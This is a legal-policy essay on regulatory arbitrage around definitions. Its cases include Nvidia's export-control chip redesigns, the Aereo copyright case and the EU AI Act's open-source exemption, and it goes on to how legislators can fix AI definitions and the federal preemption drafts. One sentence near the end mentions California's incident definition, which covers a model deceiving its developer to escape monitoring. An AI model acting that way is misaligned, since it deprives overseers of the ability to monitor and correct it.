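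In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) argues that scholars should stop calling this middle category "perfectly legal". Ordinary arbitrage closes the price gap it exploits, because traders buy where a thing is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the prices meet. Regulatory arbitrage exploits a gap created by the law, which lasts until the law changes. Partnoy would judge a company partly by whether it reasonably believed that its transaction deserved the lighter treatment. That is hard for outsiders to establish, but it's a good question to ask about Nvidia, the American chip designer.

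### Chips built to the limit

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Exporters needed a license, and BIS would deny applications by default. The rule followed letters to Nvidia and AMD in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

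A chip fell under the main control if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip operates on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the control covered it.

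Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, which had the A100's processing power but chip-to-chip links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the chip met the government's test and that buyers couldn't reprogram it to exceed the limit. It later modified its next, much faster chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800.

Controlling link speed made sense because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Thousands of chips have to train it together and constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave them idle. But engineers can work around this. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, setting aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between them.

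In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. A data-center chip scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 stayed free of the controls only if its density was below 3.2.

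| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 after US export rules stopped limiting the speed of links between chips, so it could have fast links again. It scored 2,368 on the rules' measure of computing performance, just under the limit of 2,400. Nvidia also made a version of its best gaming card, the RTX 4090, for China. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, while the Chinese version, the 4090 D, scored about 4,700, below the 4,800 limit for gaming cards.

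The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's score, which made it a poor chip for training large models. But it could read its memory faster than the H100. To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often determines how quickly it can serve a chatbot's users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments.

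Washington has since loosened the policy. It let H20 sales resume that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider licenses for stronger chips, such as the H200, case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

Nvidia can fairly argue that it did not exploit a loophole, because a published limit also permits whatever falls below it, so a seller who stays under the limit is doing what the government asked. The argument is good for the H20, which was much worse at the training that the controls were mainly meant to slow. It is weaker for the H800, which kept all of the H100's computing power and lost only the feature that brought the chip under the rule. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, evidently saw her limits as provisional. In December 2023 she warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line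 in a way that let China do AI, she would control it the very next day.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could still rent one. Under the export regulations, exporting an item mainly means shipping or transmitting it out of the United States, and an engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Malaysia doesn't move a chip. BIS had advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity is a service, which the regulations don't cover.

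Since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a license to send these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are delivered, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. Suppose a Chinese company owns a data center in Malaysia, and a Malaysian company owns an identical one there and rents every chip in it to the same Chinese company. The seller needed a license to send chips to the first data center but, on the usual reading, not to the second.

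In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The January licensing rule also required buyers to screen their own customers for unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

BIS went much further on November 19, with a rule meant to stop companies from evading the controls through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule attaches a condition to the chips instead of redefining "export" to include renting. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million points of processing power, or about 758 H100s, to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent,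 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same condition applies to later transfers and changes of use, so a data center can't buy the chips to serve a local bank and then switch them to a Chinese laboratory without a license.

Data centers that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer is American.

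Companies can design around this threshold too. A provider might keep 700 H100s for a Chinese customer at each of two sites. The total is well over the limit, but BIS counts the sites together only if the data centers are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance work and replicate data as one unit. A provider that cuts the connection could stay under the limit at both sites, but its customer could then no longer use all 1,400 chips for one training run, which is a capability that concerns BIS.

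Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about earlier rentals "contestable". Data centers that rented to Chinese companies may have broken the law without knowing it if some of those rentals already needed a license. If none did, the data centers were using a gap that BIS has now closed.

The rules' name for the chips also changed, from "advanced computing" items in earlier rules to "AI commodities" in the January rule and "Super Intelligence semiconductors" in the November rule. The change probably has no legal effect, because the licensing requirement depends on each chip's classification number, but a compliance officer searching the regulations for "AI" could miss the November rule.

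### Thousands of tiny antennas

The American company Aereo had to stay outside the legal meaning of a word, rather than under a numerical limit as the chip designers did. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to perform their works "publicly", and cable companies pay to retransmit broadcast television. Aereo wanted to charge subscribers about $8 a month to stream the same broadcasts over the internet, without paying copyright owners.

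Aereo filled warehouses with thousands of dime-sized antennas, as JD Supra's *Cheap Internet TV Thwarted* describes. When a subscriber chose a program, the system assigned her an antenna of her own, tuned it, saved a copy of the program in a folder only she could use, and streamed that copy to her a few seconds behind the live broadcast. If 10,000 people watched the same football game, Aereo made 10,000 copies.

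Aereo streamed broadcast television to subscribers through thousands of small antennas, although one large antenna would have done the job better. It built the system to fit a 2008 ruling by a federal appeals court in New York, which held that a cable company's remote video recorder did not perform programs publicly when it played each customer a copy made for that customer alone. The same court accepted Aereo's argument in 2013. Judge Denny Chin, dissenting, called the design a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance" that made sense only as a way around the law.

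In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Aereo. In 1968 and 1974, the Court had held that early cable systems didn't perform the programs they carried, because they only helped viewers receive them. Congress rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976 to reverse those decisions. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that Aereo did nearly the same thing as those cable systems and that the technical differences didn't matter to viewers or broadcasters. He also concluded that Aereo performed the programs "publicly" because it sent the same show to subscribers who were strangers to one another, even though each received a separate copy.

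Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued that a company performs a work only if it chooses the work itself, and that Aereo's subscribers did the choosing. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. The Federalist Society's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc* summarizes his complaint that the majority had reasoned from Aereo's resemblance to cable, which gives other companies no usable rule. He suspected that Aereo's service should be illegal, and left open that it might be liable on other grounds. But if the design exploited a loophole, he thought it was "the role of good lawyers to identify and exploit" loopholes and the job of Congress to close them.

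In *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo*, Scalia's dissent better explained what "perform" ordinarily requires. But the majority had unusually good evidence of Congress's purpose, because Congress had already rejected almost the same argument from cable companies, which ran a similar business. Few AI companies will face evidence like that. The majority also declined to decide how its reasoning applied to cloud storage companies, which most needed an answer because their services work in a similar way.

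After its defeat, Aereo offered to pay the fee set by law that lets cable systems retransmit broadcasts. A federal judge ruled in October 2014 that it didn't qualify, because resembling a cable system under one section of the act didn't make it a cable system under another. Aereo filed for bankruptcy a month later.

### "Open source" in the AI Act

Unlike Nvidia and Aereo, which tried to stay outside a definition, developers of AI models may have a reason to meet one, because the EU's AI Act imposes fewer duties on those who release a general-purpose model under a "free and open-source licence".

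According to the European Commission's guidelines for model providers, the developer of an exempt open-source model doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for the firms that build on the model, and doesn't need a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, since releasing a model's weights reveals little about either. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

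To qualify for the open-source exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and the license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidance, a license fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate license for certain commercial uses, or requires one once a product passes a certain number of users. The developer also can't make money from access, whether by selling the model only through its own paid website or by carrying advertisements on a free one. It can still sell optional support and premium versions.

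Meta has long described its Llama models as open source, but it releases Llama 4 under its own license.

| Term in Meta's license | Under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license | Defeats the exemption |
| Products must display "Built with Llama" | Allowed, as credit to the author |
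| Users may not apply the model to weapons, crime and other listed harms | Allowed if the limits are proportionate and based on safety |
| Individuals and companies based in the EU get no rights to the multimodal models | Defeats the exemption |

Only a handful of companies have 700 million users, so the first term affects almost no one. It still fails the test, because it matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying restriction nearly word for word. The last term prevents European firms from licensing any Llama 4 model, since all of them are multimodal, and the Commission doesn't accept limits that unfairly discriminate by country of origin.

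Deleting two clauses would solve both problems, but Meta would gain little. It would have to let its largest rivals use its work for free to avoid some paperwork, and that paperwork would still apply to its biggest models. The largest version of Llama 3.1 took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, which puts it in the systemic-risk tier. Changing the terms to avoid the duty is unattractive mostly because the duty is light.

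The guidelines aren't entirely consistent either. One paragraph says a license should allow use without any restrictions except crediting the author and sharing on the same terms, while another allows reasonable safety restrictions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, doesn't accept limits on what people may use the software for. A model whose license forbids work on weapons can therefore be open source under the EU guidelines but not to most open-source programmers. Meta uses the term more loosely than either the EU or those programmers.

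### Sharp lines and functional tests

With a precise threshold, a shipping clerk can look up a chip's score and know whether it needs a license, and a prosecutor can charge someone who ships it without one and not have to debate the purpose of export controls. But designers can also see exactly how far they must lower a chip's score to avoid the requirement. BIS took a year to restrict Nvidia's A800 and a year and a half to restrict its H20, and Nvidia could sell both in the meantime.

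A functional test, such as the majority's in *Aereo*, removes most of the profit from designing around a definition. A judge who asks what the colors in the hiring software are for will probably treat them as scores, so the chance of a fine is far above 25 percent, the point at which the redesign stops being profitable. But the test also creates uncertainty for companies that aren't trying to avoid a definition. Aereo had raised nearly $100 million from investors and won in the appeals court before it lost in the Supreme Court. A cloud storage company reading the Supreme Court's opinion could not be sure whether its own service was legal.

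A sharp numerical threshold still seems right for chips because sellers make thousands of shipping decisions, some mistakes are crimes, and BIS can change the number without going back to Congress. Such a threshold is a worse choice for a legislature that meets for a few months a year and may not return to the subject for a decade, which is how the autodialer ban became obsolete.

Functional tests work best when regulators can observe the function. Anyone who used Aereo could see that it worked like a television service. It is much harder to observe whether a recruiter relies on a score, so a test based on that reliance may be no easier to enforce than a numerical threshold.

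### Has anyone done this with AI?

Nvidia redesigned its chips around the limits. The A800 is very clear evidence of this, because Nvidia sold the unmodified A100 elsewhere and said openly that it made the Chinese version to meet the test.

The evidence about AI software is much weaker. Uber and Tesla disputed the labels for cars they had already built rather than redesigning the cars to avoid those labels. Meta withheld multimodal models from Europe in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, but it was withdrawing from a market, not redesigning a product. Facebook came closer in an example Pollman gives. In 2018, before the EU's privacy law took effect, it changed which law applied to the data of 1.5 billion users by amending its terms so that its American headquarters handled the data instead of its Irish office, but it left the product the same.

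The claim that developers hold training runs below compute thresholds to avoid regulation is so far conjecture. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and they can have other reasons for a smaller run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to better returns from reinforcement learning. Almost no hiring audits have been published in New York City, and it is equally unclear whether this is because companies design their tools to fall outside the law's definition.

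Economists who study taxes look for *bunching*, in which an unusually large number of people report incomes just below the point where the tax rate rises. The H20, at 2,368 against a limit of 2,400, fits the same pattern. A regulator could look for bunching in AI if developers had to report their numbers even for models below the threshold, but the American laws on frontier models don't require this.

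The other useful evidence that a company designed a product to avoid a definition is that the product differs only between places with different laws. Colorado's rules, which start in January, exclude some tools that only summarize information for a human reader. If a vendor replaces its scores with written summaries for customers in Denver but keeps the scores in Dallas, it is fairly clearly trying to fall outside Colorado's rules.

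## How legislators and regulators can repair definitions

If vendors in Denver do replace their scores with summaries, Colorado's Attorney General can tighten the rules within months, whereas a state whose statute spelled everything out would have to wait for its legislature. When legislators write a definition, they decide who can fix it later. They can also borrow a definition from another law, use a computer to check a draft for mistakes, leave AI out of the statute, or hope that Congress will replace the state laws with one of its own.

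### Borrowing a definition

Copying a definition from another law takes little work, and it lets a company classify a product once for several laws. A court's ruling on one law also helps lawyers predict how courts will read others with the same wording. For example, Presidents Biden and Trump used the definition in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which follows the OECD's 2019 text, in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. This count comes from Cavello, Garcia and Tursman's *Defining Technologies of Our Time* (2026), an Aspen Digital handbook that traces AI definitions back to four texts.

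States that copy a federal definition also copy its mistakes. The 2020 act covers systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023. In the handbook, Nathan Walker, who teaches AI ethics and law at Rutgers University, objects that AI agents increasingly set their own goals. He suggests that Congress write "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". But if Congress took his advice, a state that had copied the old wording into its code would keep it until state legislators amended it. A state that had cited the federal section might also keep the old wording, because such citations usually don't update automatically.

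A definition that suits the law it was written for can be wrong for another law that borrows it. The 2018 defense authorization act describes AI in five alternative ways, one of which is any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, explains in the handbook that this breadth helped the Defense Department coordinate its programs and justify its AI budget. Counting a spell-checker as AI does little harm in a budget, but in a law that requires yearly audits, the same definition would make the spell-checker's publisher pay for one. Walker notes that a 2022 act on the government's use of AI and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office still refer to the 2018 definition, although Congress wrote a newer one for the whole government in 2020.

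Switching to the OECD's revised text would not end the argument. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in the handbook that the 2023 revision is worse than the original. She writes that most readers take "infers" to mean thinking, and that its technical meaning fits only machine learning, so the definition leaves out older AI such as the chess computer Deep Blue. She also says it covers an ordinary weather forecast calculated from the laws of physics. These complaints are hard to reconcile, since both programs calculate an answer from their input by rules that people wrote. But if an expert can't tell which of them a definition covers, that is a fair criticism of it. The European Commission dealt with such cases in its guidelines, while Colorado, which used the OECD's wording in its 2024 act, had no equivalent guidance.

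Even specialists can confuse versions of a definition. The handbook lists Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act among the texts that used the OECD's 2019 definition, although the article follows the 2023 revision. A drafter who borrows a definition should therefore record its version and copy the supporting terms and any guidance with it.

Software can find some of this copying. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions that American legislators introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They compared each bill, sentence by sentence, with three model bills that outside groups had written for legislators to adapt. A bill counted as a close match if it contained near-copies of at least ten of the model's sentences. Twelve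 bills matched a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine matched one reportedly written by Workday, and four matched one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. The test would miss most borrowed definitions, because they are usually only a sentence or two long.

### Checking definitions as a network

Definitions can also fail because they don't fit together. A long bill may define dozens of terms, many using other defined terms, and a reader can't easily keep all the connections in mind. Pham and colleagues suggest drawing these connections as a diagram, with an arrow from each defined term to every other defined term that its definition uses. If the arrows lead from a term back to itself, the definitions are circular.

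They found such a loop in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress:

- To "process" means to do something with personal data, such as storing or analyzing it.
- "Personal data" means information that someone can link to a person, except de-identified data.
- The definition of "de-identified data" uses the word "process".

The arrows run from "process" to "personal data", from there to "de-identified data", and back to "process".

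Suppose a law says that de-identified records are not personal data and that only personal data can be "processed." Suppose it also counts hospital records as de-identified only if the company holding them has promised to process them without identifying anyone. If the records are personal data, the promise covers what the company does with them, so they are de-identified and therefore not personal data. But if they are not personal data, nothing the company does with them counts as processing. The promise then covers nothing, so the records are not de-identified and are personal data after all.

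A judge would get around the bill's definition of "process" by giving the word its ordinary meaning. Legislators could avoid the problem by deleting the reference to personal data from the definition and naming the kind of data wherever the bill uses the verb, as Pham and colleagues recommend.

Circular definitions in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main federal law on credit files, have caused a dispute over whether it covers data brokers, which sell information about people. A "consumer report" has to come from a "consumer reporting agency", and an agency is a business that gathers information in order to supply consumer reports. Data brokers have argued that they are not agencies because they don't sell consumer reports. Under the same definitions, what they sell isn't a consumer report if they are not agencies. A regulator can use the same circular reasoning to conclude that a broker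 is an agency and its files are reports. The circular definitions allow both conclusions, so the answer has to come from the other parts of the definitions, such as whether the information bears on a person's creditworthiness.

Counting the arrows shows which definitions matter most. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, a bill with 60 defined terms, gave these results:

| Term | Other definitions that use it, out of 59 |
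|---|---|
| Individual | 36 |
| Covered data | 26 |
| Collect | 19 |
| Process | 17 |
| Transfer | 17 |

The bill defines an "individual" as a person residing in the United States, which excludes a Canadian tourist. This definition affects more than half of the others. Some terms also depend on many others. "Sensitive covered data" uses 18 defined terms, so a change to any of them could alter which data get extra protection. A definition that uses no other defined terms may be self-explanatory or too vague. Pham and colleagues suggest that "clear and conspicuous" may be too vague.

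This check takes little work, apart from extracting text from bills that legislatures publish in different formats. It finds only some mistakes, though. An arrow shows that one definition mentions a term, but the definition may not depend on that term. Definitions can also have a gap without forming a loop. In California's SB 53, "large frontier developer" depends on "frontier developer", which depends on "frontier model", then "foundation model", then "artificial intelligence model". That chain has no loop, yet on a literal reading nobody has duties for a model that two companies trained in turn. New York's "large frontier model" would not appear on the drawing because the act never defines it, though a simple search for undefined terms would have found it.

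### Letting someone update the definition

Even a good definition can go out of date, so many AI laws let somebody revise or interpret the ones they contain.

| Law | Who acts | What they can do | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology | Recommend changes to definitions every year | Legislators, by doing nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | Make rules under the act | Courts, or a new statute |
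| EU AI Act | European Commission | Change the 10^25 threshold; publish guidelines | Parliament or national governments, for the threshold |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Attorney General | Make rules on what "materially influences" a decision | Courts, or a new statute |

California's method is the slowest. The department's first recommendations on "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are due by January 1, 2027. If it proposed a new computing threshold that day, legislators would normally finish a bill by September, and the bill would take effect in January 2028. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the proposal would take about 3.3×10^25 when the new threshold took effect.

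The delay has benefits. Elected legislators vote on who has to obey the law, and a developer planning a months-long training run can see a change coming. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether a developer can determine before training starts that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that. Those are sensible questions for any regulator with power over a definition.

Colorado's Attorney General took only from August to October 2026 to choose between two meanings of a *de minimis* factor. The choice affects which employers owe applicants an explanation, and no legislator voted on it. The process has some legitimacy because voters elect the Attorney General and the state took public comments. The larger problem is uncertainty, because a successor could switch to the other meaning just as quickly.

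New York's regulator has a similar power to make rules, but probably couldn't use it to replace 10^26 with another number, since an agency's rule can't normally override a figure in the statute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a *delegated act*, a binding measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period to six months. The Commission can't use this power to change the definition of an AI system. Its 2021 proposal would have allowed something close to that, because it defined AI by an annex of techniques that the Commission could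 amend. Legislators deleted the annex and fixed the definition in the Act.

Deleting the annex may have given the Commission a less accountable way to adjust what the definition covers. The Commission has since published guidelines that exclude whole classes of software from the definition, and neither the Parliament nor the Council could veto them. The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models also exists only in guidelines. Guidelines don't bind the courts, but a small company is unlikely to spend years in litigation to prove that its regulator misread the law.

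Laws also cause problems when they give nobody the power to add detail. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require outside audits of large AI developers. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but the act doesn't expressly let any agency make rules about what this requires. Bullock predicts that auditors will compete by lowering their standards, because the companies they audit pay them and will prefer undemanding auditors.

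It seems best for legislators to define the concept and regulators to decide the numbers and examples. A statute could cover "the most capable models", set a starting threshold, and let an agency move it within a fixed range after six months' notice. Laboratories would have time to plan, and the agency couldn't extend a law on frontier models to ordinary software. In federal law, Congress would have to grant that power expressly, since courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear word.

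### Leaving AI out of the law

Some laws may not need a definition of AI. In the handbook's closing essay, Nicholas Garcia of Aspen Digital argues that most of the harms people associate with AI, such as discrimination, deception and unsafe products, are much older than the technology. A law against the harm applies whatever caused it. An employer that unlawfully rejects women breaks the same rule whether the decision came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a prejudiced manager, so it can't avoid the rule by changing its software.

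Garcia adds that rules written around one technology often favor it by accident. American telecommunications law assumed telephone calls over dedicated circuits, which made data networks hard to classify when they arrived. Early internet copyright law assumed large central platforms that could take down infringing material after a complaint, so it applies poorly to systems in which users exchange files directly. The handbook also notes that the release of ChatGPT led the OECD to revise its definition, while the approach of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which depends on whether software affects important decisions, needed no revision.

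This argument is strong for harms that a victim can see. It is weaker for a rejected applicant who never learns that software ranked her low. A law requiring that she be told must define which software it covers. General laws also tend to apply after the harm is done, which is a poor way to deal with a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A legislature that wants testing before release has to specify which models to test.

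A law that drops the word "AI" still has to define what it covers. Colorado's 2026 act no longer depends on whether a tool is AI, so nobody has to argue about whether logistic regression counts, but the act needed a list of fourteen exclusions to limit its scope. General laws also contain disputed terms. The parties in *Mobley v. Workday* have argued for years over "agent" and "employment agency", which appear in statutes that Congress wrote long before anybody sold hiring software.

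The federal courts have met the same difficulty in their rules of evidence. Expert witnesses have to show that their methods are reliable, but a lawyer might offer a program's output without calling an expert. In August 2025 the judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would have applied the experts' standard to "machine-generated evidence", a phrase that avoids defining AI. The drafters then needed an exception for simple scientific instruments, because otherwise a lawyer might have to prove that a thermometer is reliable. Judges would have had to decide whether a breath-alcohol analyzer or a DNA-matching program was simple. The work has since stalled, partly over how to define AI.

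Garcia suggests that legislators ask whether a law's purpose depends on a product being AI, though he doesn't claim that they should always avoid defining AI. A ban on discriminatory hiring serves its purpose whether or not the product is AI. Rules on the most powerful models need some proxy for "powerful", and a definition that mentions computing power at least makes that proxy explicit.

### Replacing state laws with a federal one

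A single federal statute could give the whole country one set of definitions by displacing state law, which is called *preemption*. But a clause that displaces state "AI laws" would need its own definition of which laws those are.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions for laws that promoted AI. Negotiators cut it to five years, and then the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

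The most recent proposal with a published text is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). For three years, the draft would displace any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would not displace laws of general application or laws about what happens after deployment, such as how companies offer or use a product. "Development" means what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning, and evaluating whether the model is safe enough to release.

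Here is how the two clauses would probably apply to some state laws, based on a literal reading. No court has considered either text.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 on frontier models | Displaced | Displaced |
| Colorado's notices and explanations for hiring software | Displaced | Survives |
| California's duty to assess privacy risks before training some decision tools on personal data | Displaced | Disputed |
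| California's AB 2013 on training data summaries | Displaced | Disputed |
| California's permits for testing autonomous vehicles | Probably displaced | Probably survives |

Colorado's duties to job applicants apply when an employer uses hiring software, so the 2026 federal draft would not displace them. But suppose Colorado also required vendors to test hiring software for bias before selling it. The state could probably enforce that requirement against a vendor that builds its product by writing instructions for a licensed language model, because the vendor hasn't changed the model. A vendor that fine-tunes the same model, retraining it on old hiring decisions, could argue that federal law displaces the requirement, because the draft counts fine-tuning as development. Some vendors might then fine-tune a model slightly just to avoid the test. The blurred line between a model and a system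 has rarely mattered in state law, but it would then determine which vendors a state could regulate.

A general right to have a company delete personal data would survive under the draft. California's rule on training decision tools is harder to classify, because it is part of a general privacy law but applies specifically to training. AB 2013 is also hard to classify. xAI could argue that a duty to describe training data regulates development. California could reply that the duty applies only when a company offers its system to the public, and that the draft protects laws on offering products.

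A company testing a driverless prototype in San Francisco is evaluating whether its software is safe enough before it sells anything, which closely resembles part of the draft's definition of development. The state's best answer is that its permits regulate cars on public roads, whether or not they contain an AI model. The SAE's levels likewise describe what a car does without referring to AI. The state should win, but a manufacturer with a strict regulator would have a reason to argue that its testing counts as development.

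Bullock, a lawyer who writes about AI safety, reports that commentators already disagree about the clause. Some think it would displace only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. He thinks a court would probably read it more broadly. He also points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no precedent to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that many state laws mix duties on developers with duties on the companies that use their products. A chatbot law that required changes to a model's training might or might not be preempted.

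The draft would also override state laws without fully replacing them. Its preemption clause covers the development of any AI model, but its main safety duties apply only to frontier models from developers with revenue above $50 million. California now requires a start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains a model with 2×10^26 operations to report serious incidents and describe the model publicly. The draft would remove those duties without imposing equivalent federal ones. It would also prevent states from passing their own laws on the training of a model that used 5×10^25 operations, however dangerous the model was. California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but the draft's doesn't.

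The case for uniformity is still serious. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the sponsors gave the need for it as a main reason for the draft. Laboratories already face different deadlines for reporting a serious incident in California and New York, and Illinois has chosen New York's 72 hours. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to supervise technology with large consequences for national security, and that it needs to start building that expertise now. The draft would help by letting the Commerce Department make rules on the quality of the documents companies publish. California has no such power, and Bullock says xAI satisfies the state with a cursory safety plan.

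The states can reply that they acted first and that Congress is borrowing their work, since some of the draft's transparency provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word. The states have also been quicker than Congress to fix their definitions. Their best reply is that the draft would displace their frontier model laws, which mostly agree, and leave in place the confusion over automated decisions, where they differ much more. California and New York already agree on what a frontier model is, and the draft uses much the same definition.

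Few people are satisfied with the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a different bill, which would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had published no text, so nobody could say which state laws the bill would override. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard is possible.

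Congress could avoid much of the dispute by naming the statutes it wants to displace. Bullock says that many of the draft's opponents would drop their objections if it clearly displaced only the state frontier laws and imposed federal duties of the same kind in their place. But a state could then pass a similar law under a new name. To cover such laws, Congress would have to add "and any similar law", and courts would have to decide what "similar" means.
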